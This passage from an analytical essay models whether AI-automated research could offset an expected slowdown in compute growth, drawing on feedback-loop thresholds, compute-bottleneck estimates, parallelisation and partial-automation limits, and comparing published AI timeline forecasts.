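The simulations concern AI that can do nearly all the research, and the success rates of OpenAI's agents show that AI companies haven't reached that point. If investment slowed before they did, the initial speed-up would be smaller, and human researchers would limit how much self-improvement could add.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The self-improvement loop has three links, and acceleration sustains itself if the product of their strengths is greater than 1.

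The first link is the return to research, the same r as before. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about 3x a year. The second link is the effect of efficiency on capability. Across past models, a 1% increase in effective compute goes with a rise of 0.065 ECI points. The third link is the effect of capability on research effort. By the first two estimates, a 1% increase in research effort leads to 1% more efficiency and 0.065 more ECI points. For that gain to raise research effort by another 1%, each ECI point has to raise it by about 15%.

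For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this standard, the loop would have been self-sustaining if switching to the newer model had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Staff reports of a fourfold uplift imply a gain of about 9% per point, which is probably an overestimate.

A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress. At 9% per point, each software improvement would lead to another about 0.56 times as large, then one about 0.32 times as large, and so on, eventually totaling about 2.3 times the original. That might help a great deal in a slowdown, although it would take several generations of models and some outside source of new research effort.

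The threshold depends on how fast software has been improving. If efficiency has grown 10x a year, as Ho suggests, instead of 3x, and nothing else in the calculation changes, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point. The inferred 9% would then be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

That doesn't prove that acceleration has begun, because the other figures probably have to change too. At 0.065 points per 1% of effective compute, software progress of 10x a year would by itself raise the ECI by 15 points a year. Epoch AI has measured a rise of 14 points a year for the best models since late 2024, from software and compute together, so either 10x or 0.065 must be too high. If software improved 10x a year while training compute grew 4.5x, each 1% of effective compute would have to add less than 0.065 points to the ECI, and the threshold would be about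 13%.

Research effort may also have grown faster than 3x a year, because OpenAI has been devoting a much larger share of its research compute to coding agents. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their estimate because that share was probably still small. If total research effort has been growing 3.7x a year or more, the threshold would rise back above the inferred gain even with software at 10x.

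The 9% also measures only the productivity of people, who are one input to research. If labour has an exponent of 0.67, as in the version of the compute-slowdown model that includes staff, a fourfold uplift in their productivity raises research effort about 2.5-fold, or 6% per ECI point, which is below even the 7% threshold. The evidence so far suggests that the loop amplifies progress but can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself. Newer models may have brought it closer to doing so, but nobody outside the companies has the data to check.

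### Loops through hardware and the wider economy

AI can also help design better chips, build more of them, and earn the money to pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops with the software loop in a single model of the economy. In this model, progress in one kind of research helps the others, and part of any extra output pays for more research and compute. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop would be strong enough alone.

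In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues find that if AI automates the same share of tasks in every part of the economy, 8% is enough to double the long-run growth rate and 13% makes growth explosive. In one simulation, AI instead does all software research but only 5% of the work in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years.

These thresholds are low because the model assumes extra output from automated tasks can always make up for slow progress elsewhere. In an economy with bottlenecks, AI labour would become less valuable as it became more plentiful, and growth would gradually slow unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly. Just above a threshold, growth could also take many decades to become dramatic.

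Hardware research matters most in the model. Automating a hardware research task does about ten times as much to cause explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods. Historically, hardware research has had much higher returns than software research. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of r of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, though they suspect both are somewhat too high. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the loop through chip technology about 65%, and the loop through chip production about 80%.

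The loops most likely to be strong enough are therefore the slowest to act, and some of them depend on the investment that has slowed. More revenue can't raise compute quickly, because data centres and chip factories take a long time to build. If investors have lost confidence, companies may also be unable to borrow against future revenue in the meantime.

Better chip designs are a partial exception, because they increase the compute that a flat budget can buy. With r at 0.7 and research fully automated, effective compute could keep growing 13.5x a year if AI raised compute growth from the 1.4x a year assumed in the earlier illustration to about 2.2x. The new chips would still have to be manufactured, so better designs would help little at first.

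## What could hold the feedback loop back?

In the simple growth model, automated research needs only AI researchers. Real research also needs chips for experiments, ways to divide work among many agents, and progress on every part of training, including the parts AI is bad at. Any of these could hold the loop back even if r were well above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, think the loop could plausibly overcome such frictions (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). But they call the evidence on compute mixed and find little or no direct evidence on hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes.

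### Experiments need chips

Researchers usually have to run a new training method to learn whether it works. Final training runs take up less than a quarter of research and development (R&D) compute spending at the companies that Denain and Wu studied, and much of the rest goes to experiments. Epoch AI points out that even MiniMax and Z.ai, which can copy others' discoveries, spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

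Economists use a constant-elasticity production function to describe how well one input can replace another. Applied to AI research, it is

pace of software progress = [½ × E<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here E is experiment compute and L is research labour, human and AI, both as multiples of their current amounts, so today's pace is 1. The parameter ρ sets how easily labour can replace compute. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of E × L, and enough labour can make progress arbitrarily fast. If ρ is negative, progress on fixed compute has a maximum speed. At ρ = −1, for example, progress behaves as if half the time needed for a discovery were spent thinking and half running experiments. Unlimited labour would remove the thinking time and double the pace, as in Amdahl's law.

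Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, uses this formula to calculate the maximum speeds in the table. The other columns show the results of the same formula for the speed-ups needed to offset a fall in compute growth from 4.5x to 1.4x a year. The required speed-up is 1.5x if software was improving 10x a year, 2.1x if it was improving 3x a year, and 3.4x if it was improving 3x a year and half of that improvement depended on scale.

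| ρ | Maximum speed-up on fixed compute | Labour needed for 1.5 | Labour needed for 2.1 | Labour needed for 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 2.3x | 4.4x | 12x |
| −0.2 | 32 | 2.3x | 5.0x | 17x |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 2.4x | 6.1x | 41x |
| −0.5 | 4 | 2.5x | 6.9x | 140x |
| −1 | 2 | 3.0x | Out of reach | Out of reach |

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of US manufacturing. Epoch AI had argued that a bottleneck this strong would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. Estimates from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. At −0.4, a sixfold increase in research labour would still be enough for a speed-up of 2.1. Even at −1, the maximum speed-up is just under 2.1. A compute bottleneck could therefore rule out an explosion and still let efficiency gains offset slower investment growth, at least at first.

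These maximum speeds also depend on the equal weights. If a company spends its research budget well, each input's share of spending should match its weight. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion. Subtracting R&D compute and inference leaves about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else, so compute, including final training runs, made up at least 59% of R&D spending. OpenAI's staff survey implied the same weight for compute, while the compute-slowdown model used 0.33.

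| ρ | Maximum speed-up, compute weight 0.33 | Compute weight 0.5 | Compute weight 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 256 | 32 | 14 |
| −0.4 | 16 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| −1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

AI labour also runs on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Suppose agents use 10% of a company's research compute and experiments use the rest. Raising the agents' share to 40% quadruples AI labour but cuts experiments by a third. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, research becomes 1.4 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times if experiments had not been cut.

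### Do experiments get cheaper?

An offset might not last if experiments were the bottleneck. Suppose compute stopped growing, ρ were −0.4, and unlimited AI labour made software progress 5.7 times as fast. Progress would then slow, because research effort could not increase any further while improvements kept getting harder to find. If each doubling of efficiency halved the pace (β of 1), software progress would fall below 2.4 times its old rate, the speed needed for an offset, within three months, and below its old rate within nine. With β at 0.43, as in the slower version of the fading loop, those drops would take about six and 21 months. If compute kept growing 1.4x a year, progress would eventually settle at the rate in the strict compute-slowdown model, about a fifth of the old pace.

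This changes if better software makes experiments cheaper too. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then grow with software efficiency A:

[½ × (A × E)<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × (A × L)<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup> = A × [½ × E<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

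Research effort grows at the same rate as A for any value of ρ, so whether progress accelerates again depends on r. This result assumes that software gains help experiments and AI researchers equally. But gains in the efficiency of running models may help less with experiments that consist mostly of training.

Sceptics argue that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, because small ones can mislead. The number of these large experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute used in a frontier run. Better software raises the effective compute of both by the same factor, so the number stays the same.

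*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tested both views on 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). This is the percentage by which companies increase compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that limited compute does not set a maximum speed for progress.

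| What counts as an input alongside labour | Estimate of σ | Standard error, allowing for poor data | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 0.66 | Labour can largely replace compute |
| Experiments near frontier size | −0.10 | 0.42 | Labour can't replace experiments at all |

The results differ because compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier-sized experiments have become more expensive. Companies bought far more compute per employee as its price fell, which suggests that compute and labor are substitutes. But they also kept paying for frontier-sized experiments despite the rising cost, as if they had no alternative. The estimate of σ based on frontier-sized experiments is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is below 1 and software doesn't make experiments cheaper, an explosion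 would require progress to accelerate even with a fixed human workforce, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's other R&D spending in 2024 at more than nine times its spending on final runs. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the estimates, but assuming a fixed ratio means the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites.

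One statistical finding favours the second version. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the result, but doing so reversed it. This evidence would be more convincing with better data, since both versions could be wrong. Both also treat all labour as the same, so they can't capture the effect of AI researchers who think faster or better than anyone a company could hire.

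The history of AI is hard to reconcile with a strongly negative ρ for raw compute. The formula treats labour and compute symmetrically, so with a negative ρ, a fixed staff would also cap the speed of research, even with unlimited compute. Training compute has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, much faster than research staff. If ρ were −0.4, labour would have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies would have had little reason to keep buying so much compute for research.

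This objection doesn't apply to frontier-sized experiments, because their number has not grown. Forethought argues that it has fallen over the past decade, as the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet software progress didn't slow. A plateau would also stop the largest runs from growing, so a company's research compute would be enough for about as many frontier-sized experiments each year as before.

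Forethought has other reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks in AI research than in manufacturing. Economic studies typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automation could increase AI labour by several orders of magnitude. Companies also reorganise over time to make better use of whatever is plentiful, which is why long-run estimates of ρ tend to be closer to 0. Automated researchers could design better experiments, start with smaller ones and stop failing ones early. In a survey of eight human AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

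Forethought settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, largely because it finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible. It bases that judgement on conversations with AI researchers and reasoning about what they could do with abundant labour, so a sceptic could accept a lower maximum. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, defining an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year on existing hardware. For offsetting slower investment growth, the exact value of ρ within Forethought's range hardly matters, because ten times the labour makes research 2.8 times as fast at −0.2 and 3.2 times as fast at 0.

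### Dividing the work

A second research team that does the same work as the first only repeats its discoveries, whereas a second identical factory doubles output. Standard growth models allow for some duplication through the parameter λ, but they still assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

Trammell argued in July 2026 that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers it brought in with today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement, and some steps depend on earlier ones. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and includes the software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Useful research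 effort is limited by the scarcer of two things, the number of researchers or the tools for using them together.

If r is high enough for an explosion in the standard model, the outcome then depends on how quickly these tools improve.

| How fast tools for parallel work improve | Result after AI automates research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | An explosion, as in the standard model |
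| More slowly than research effort, but faster than the technology being researched | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | Possibly a higher growth rate, but no lasting acceleration |

The last outcome could still be an offset, so limits on parallel work could prevent an explosion without preventing efficiency gains from replacing investment.

Coordination may be easier for AI than for people. New copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately, so Trammell expects a large one-off increase in how many researchers can work together. But the copies also share blind spots. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make copies differ from one another more than human colleagues do.

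Other effects of automation don't depend on adding researchers. Each AI researcher could get better at choosing what to work on, and none would leave to found a competitor. To find out how much adding researchers helps, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the NanoGPT problem for a fixed period and seeing when additional agents mostly duplicate work. METR's related finding that agents' gains on NanoGPT level off concerns total spending, not how many agents work at once.

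Waiting time is harder to remove than poor coordination. Extra chips can't always shorten a training run, because some of its calculations depend on earlier ones. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lasted 1.4x longer each year since 2020, and expects them to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could repeatedly improve the same model through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch, but they don't know how much this would help.

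*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that if the time between generations of AI can't fall below some minimum, an intelligence explosion turns into ordinary exponential growth. Efficiency gains could still offset slower investment growth. Improving efficiency 9.6x in a year would take a 3.1x gain from each of two generations, or 1.8x from each of four.

### When AI improves only part of the process

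In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. That share is rising quickly in AI research. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's R&D work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

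Tadepalli derives a formula for the most that automating some tasks can achieve while people still have to do the others. The table applies it to unlimited AI labour. In the middle column, extra work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another. The last column uses Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of 0.61, at which it partly can.

| Share of research work AI can do | Maximum increase in research effort, no substitution between tasks | Maximum increase, some substitution |
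|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4x | 2.2x |
| 50% | 2x | 5.9x |
| 75% | 4x | 35x |
| 90% | 10x | 370x |

Anthropic's researchers could gain more than the first row shows, because AI also helps people with tasks it can't complete alone. The limit loosens quickly as AI takes over more of the work. In 80% of cases in Tadepalli's simulations, the efficiency of AI labour is a tighter constraint than the range of tasks it can do.

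The results of research can be uneven as well. AI may be very good at improving one part of the training process and no help with another. Cunningham and colleagues show what follows if the compute costs of two necessary parts add up:

1/A = 1/A<sub>1</sub> + 1/A<sub>2</sub>

A is overall efficiency, and A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> are the efficiencies of the two parts. Suppose each part accounts for half of a training cost of 100 units, and A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> have both been growing 3x a year. If AI then makes progress on the second part three times as fast but doesn't speed up the first, A<sub>2</sub> grows 27x a year (3 × 3 × 3) while A<sub>1</sub> still grows 3x.

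| Year | Cost of part 1 | Cost of part 2 | Total cost | Efficiency gain that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 1 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 18.5 | 5.4x |
| 2 | 5.6 | 0.07 | 5.6 | 3.3x |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.003 | 1.9 | 3.0x |

Overall progress starts at twice its old speed, but after a year the second part costs almost nothing and improving it further barely helps. Even if AI made the second part free immediately, the total extra gain would be only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". The acceleration could continue if AI then learned to improve the first part, so a series of spurts might keep offsetting slower investment growth.

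Some parts of the process also have little room for improvement. If code uses 50% of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient. At the 9.6x a year needed for an offset, a twofold gain is less than four months of progress. AI is also especially good at optimising such code, because a computer can check the result quickly. New model designs have more room for improvement, but testing them takes longer and costs more. The easiest gains for AI to find may therefore run out first.

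Research judgement may be the slowest part to improve. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers balance many goals and get many ideas to work together. A model that does better on a test is not always more useful to people. Lambert also recalls that AutoML, which automated the search for model designs and settings, caused excitement during his PhD but never changed how he worked.

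Lambert expects each round of self-improvement to lose some of its potential gains. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and fewer could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to face the same problem, partly because similar models tend to propose similar solutions. People will also keep arguing over which projects get the chips.

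Lambert's forecast that progress will look more linear than exponential has not held up well so far, given how quickly time horizons have grown in 2026. But those measurements are weighted toward tasks that are easy to check, and his argument is mainly about tasks that are not. His "lossy" loop could still offset slower investment growth. He expects AI to permanently raise the speed and scale of experiments, and doubts only that it will find the next major breakthrough.

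Self-improvement might also sustain progress in some abilities but not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. Progress in programming and mathematics could continue at the same pace on limited compute while progress in messier work slowed.

### Which limit would matter first?

If compute growth slowed today, the work that people still do would probably limit the feedback loop most. AI completes only about a quarter of Anthropic's R&D work with little supervision, and engineers already struggle to review all the code it writes. But most forecasts put the investment slowdown around 2028. If automation continues at anything like its 2026 pace, people will do much less of the work by then.

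Compute for experiments would probably become the main limit, because an investment plateau would slow its growth just as AI labour became abundant. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. With that much labour, extra researchers would add little unless they could get more out of each experiment. Rapid gains from the easiest improvements could hide this limit for a few months. Coordination problems would matter more as the number of agents grew, while the length of training runs would mainly limit an explosive acceleration in progress.

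Developers would have little spare compute to put into experiments. In 2024, OpenAI could have increased its spending on experiments and other research by only about 11% by cancelling every final training run. Any larger increase would require taking chips away from serving customers, which would reduce revenue just as investors were becoming less willing to pay for new chips.

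## How have forecasters treated a plateau?

Forecasts of AI progress into the 2030s depend on how fast compute grows after about 2028 and, if that growth slows, on whether AI-driven research can compensate. Most forecasters who address compute growth expect it to slow. They disagree much more about how far AI-driven research could compensate, and several now expect AI to automate AI research before compute growth slows.

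### The late 2020s as a window

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, that human-level AI would probably either arrive this decade or take much longer. Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about 3.2x (half an order of magnitude) a year. Much of the growth in compute came from steps that companies can take only once, such as raising budgets from millions of dollars to many billions. Aschenbrenner therefore expected progress to slow in the early 2030s unless AI had reached human level first, and considered it "strikingly plausible" that AI would do so by 2027.

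Aschenbrenner also thought that automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress, about five orders of magnitude, in a year or less, which would make software progress at least ten times as fast. On the same figures, software progress would only have to double to replace all the growth in compute, so automated research could still make up for the lost growth even if it sped up software progress far less than he expected.

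Benjamin Todd makes a similar argument with more recent figures in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. The compute available for AI has been growing about 3x a year, and Todd expects this to continue until at least 2028. After that, chip production becomes the main limit. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them, so their share can double only once more. Further growth would require new factories, and only one company, ASML, makes the most complex machines they need. Todd thinks ASML might support only 20% more chip production a year from 2029. With chips improving 30% a year, compute would grow about 1.5x a year.

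Electricity could also limit growth. At current sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would take that to 40%.

Todd estimates that progress which used to take two years would then take three to five. It would take about three years if software kept improving at its old rate of 3x a year. If growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply, the same progress might take five to seven years. To prevent any slowdown, software would have to improve 6x a year if compute had been growing 3x a year, or 8x if compute had been growing 4x. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast as before.

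Even Todd does not treat the slowdown as certain. If AI were earning trillions of dollars, companies could pay two or three times as much for electricity, because it is a small part of the cost of running models. TSMC could also expand much faster with that much money available, as it has spent only $150 billion on new plant and equipment over the past five years.

In March 2025, the first version of Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* said that either AI systems would become capable of triggering an acceleration, or progress would most likely slow significantly. The update allows for AI that can "sustain or accelerate its progress", which adds the possibility that AI only offsets slower investment growth.

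Todd gives very roughly a 40% chance that AI will have transformative effects within the next few years, and another 30% chance that progress will begin to slow around 2029 but AI will still become transformative before 2036. The remaining 30% includes scenarios in which AI spends decades able to handle clearly defined tasks but not messy ones. Todd warns that any of these estimates could change by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

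On the slower path, a plateau only delays the feedback loop. AI that is close to automating software engineering in 2029 might still automate it in the early 2030s and then speed up research. Some people at AI companies have gone further and described their AGI timelines as bimodal, with AGI arriving either soon or much later. *METR Time Horizons* calls this description a bit overstated.

### Forecasts that model the feedback loop

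Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds was an early attempt to model the loop formally. In the model, AI automates a growing share of both research and the wider economy, and companies invest more as AI becomes more useful, so spending tends to surge just as automation gets going. Davidson gave about a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to being able to do all of it in under three years, and about a 25% chance that this would take less than one year. If investment plateaued before automation got going, spending would no longer rise with AI's usefulness.

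The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to being superintelligent during 2027, before the investment slowdown that most analysts expect around 2028.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later checked the group's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this estimate to about 75% when more data came in. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But they expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, which would delay this period further unless AI research made up for the loss. A small delay can therefore become a larger one, because it pushes more of the remaining work into years of slower growth.

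The group now uses the AI Futures Model, which simulates compute, human researchers and AI's contribution to research together, and assumes that compute growth will slow gradually. Its forecasts have changed several times.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The *AI 2027* scenario reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
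| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The group says an automated coder has arrived when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The standard for a superhuman AI researcher is higher, and is met when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

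Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the change in April partly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. After being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the time horizon an automated coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, so the forecast depends a good deal on his impression of one model.

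In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies engineers' productivity. They assumed that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 2x grows to 3x, 5x, 9x and then 17x. They estimated that uplift for coders at AI companies was already about 2x and that the trend would bring it to 20x in 2028. In their model, that is enough to start noticeably accelerating AI progress, at about the time when compute growth is expected to slow.

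METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecast much more than any of these adjustments did. If AI accounts for 80% of the 1.9x acceleration that METR measured, it contributes a speed-up of about 1.7x (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

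The group now gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. It used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
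| Extending the growth in how much each ECI point raises research productivity | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All of these dates fall in 2028 or earlier, so a slowdown in compute growth would come too late to affect them much. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use information from one company, Anthropic, and METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic kept private had several plausible interpretations. With METR's figure of 1.4x for all developers, the same calculation would attribute a speed-up of only about 1.3x to AI.

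The February date is the least reliable. The group got it by keeping only the simulations that matched an outcome with a very low probability under the model. When the group also required those simulations to show a 1.2x speed-up in May, the date moved later. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why their model had missed the acceleration, but reached no strong conclusion.

Other forecasters reacted to the METR report in different ways. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the report, shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, and that many of the new forecasts correct for earlier evidence people should already have taken into account. Mowshowitz puts the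 chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028.

Naam objects to the kind of evidence these forecasts use, and argues that the gap between METR's tests and the companies' own records is growing. If so, a forecast that treats a test result as a measure of research ability will predict too early a date for automation, and may miss a plateau that would come first.

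### Why some forecasters expect compute to set the pace

The economist Ege Erdil made what 80,000 Hours calls probably the most influential case against near-term AGI. In *The case for multidecade AI timelines* (Epoch AI, 2025), Erdil doubts that software could advance quickly on its own, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Erdil expected AI to take over all remote work only around 2045, after a long expansion of compute and of AI's role in the economy. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, also thinks AI self-improvement depends on compute.

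The economist Basil Halperin has argued that spending on AI can grow faster than the economy only until it reaches the largest share of GDP that investors will give it, after which it can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grew 3% a year and chips improved 49% a year, compute would then grow about 1.5x a year, the same rate that Todd gets from limits on chip production. If AI made the economy grow much faster, the limit would rise too. Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, list power, capital and economic growth as possible constraints on compute. But they think the feedback loop has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

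Anson Ho is less sceptical than Erdil. In the essay on software progress for Epoch AI, Ho points out that some earlier analyses of a software intelligence explosion assume software improves only 3x a year, which makes an explosion look too unlikely. Nearly all earlier analyses also ignore that some improvements give larger gains in larger training runs, which makes an explosion look too likely. Ho doesn't think the evidence shows which error is larger.

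Most of these arguments are about an explosion. In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a roughly 50% chance that one is feasible. He defined it as software progress that raises effective compute more than 500-fold above trend, which is equivalent to about five years of progress at 3.5x a year.

Greenblatt's inputs put software progress on fixed compute close to the threshold for an explosion. The inputs are annual growth of 3.5x in software efficiency, 1.6x in research labour and 4x in compute, with research exponents of 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for compute. Total research effort then grows about 2.3x a year, which gives an r of 1.5. On fixed compute, only labour can grow in response to better software, so r falls to 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9. An explosion needs more than 1. If software efficiency grew 4x a year instead, the result would be 0.99. If each efficiency gain also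 made AI researchers more capable, as Greenblatt thinks likely, it would be well above 1.

Even the lowest of these values, 0.9, is above the threshold of about 0.87 that the earlier calculation gave for a lasting offset, assuming fully automated research and compute growing 1.4x a year. Someone could therefore accept Greenblatt's more pessimistic inputs, reject an explosion, and still expect AI to make up for slower investment.

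Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, gives a range of outcomes for automated research in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He starts from a figure given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says human researchers make each company's methods about four times as efficient every year. This yearly gain would have to rise to about 13x to offset a fall in compute growth from 4.5x to 1.4x a year.

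| Ball's case for automated research | Efficiency gain per year | Enough for an offset? |
|---|---|---|
| People were already finding most of the practical gains, and AI adds a fifth | 4.8x | No |
| AI doubles the yearly gain | 8x | No, but it replaces about 60% of the lost growth |
| Gains grow in line with the number of researchers, which rises tenfold | 40x | Yes, easily |

Ball considers the last case unlikely. If that is right, improvements within the current paradigm would not be enough on their own to offset slower investment growth. AI could also help researchers investigate new paradigms, but Ball does not estimate how much this would add. Writing in early 2026, Ball also expects huge new data centres to add to progress during the year, so the essay describes what automation might do during a compute boom rather than after one.

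### Stated odds and official scenarios

Forecasters have given probabilities for several different events, but few of these forecasts mention how fast compute would be growing at the time. A 2025 pilot study by METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, about a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029. Jack Clark of Anthropic has given odds on an AI that can build its own successor.

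| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, METR's 2025 pilot study | AI progress becomes three times as fast by 2029 | 8% |
| Experts, METR's 2025 pilot study | AI progress becomes three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| Todd, October 2026 | AI has transformative effects within the next few years | 40% |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
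| Greenblatt, early 2025 | Software-only explosion is feasible | About 50% |
| Clark | AI that can build its successor by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% |

To offset a fall in compute growth, AI would only have to keep overall progress at its old pace, not cause the threefold acceleration considered in the METR study. The low odds superforecasters gave that acceleration are therefore not direct evidence against an offset. The odds may also be out of date, since METR's staff would not now be surprised if Anthropic's progress had already become three times as fast.

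Clark's forecast leaves a 40% chance that AI still can't build its successor when compute growth is due to slow. In that case, human researchers would still be doing some essential part of the work when the plateau begins. Even if AI can build its successor by then, it may still need more and more compute to keep making progress.

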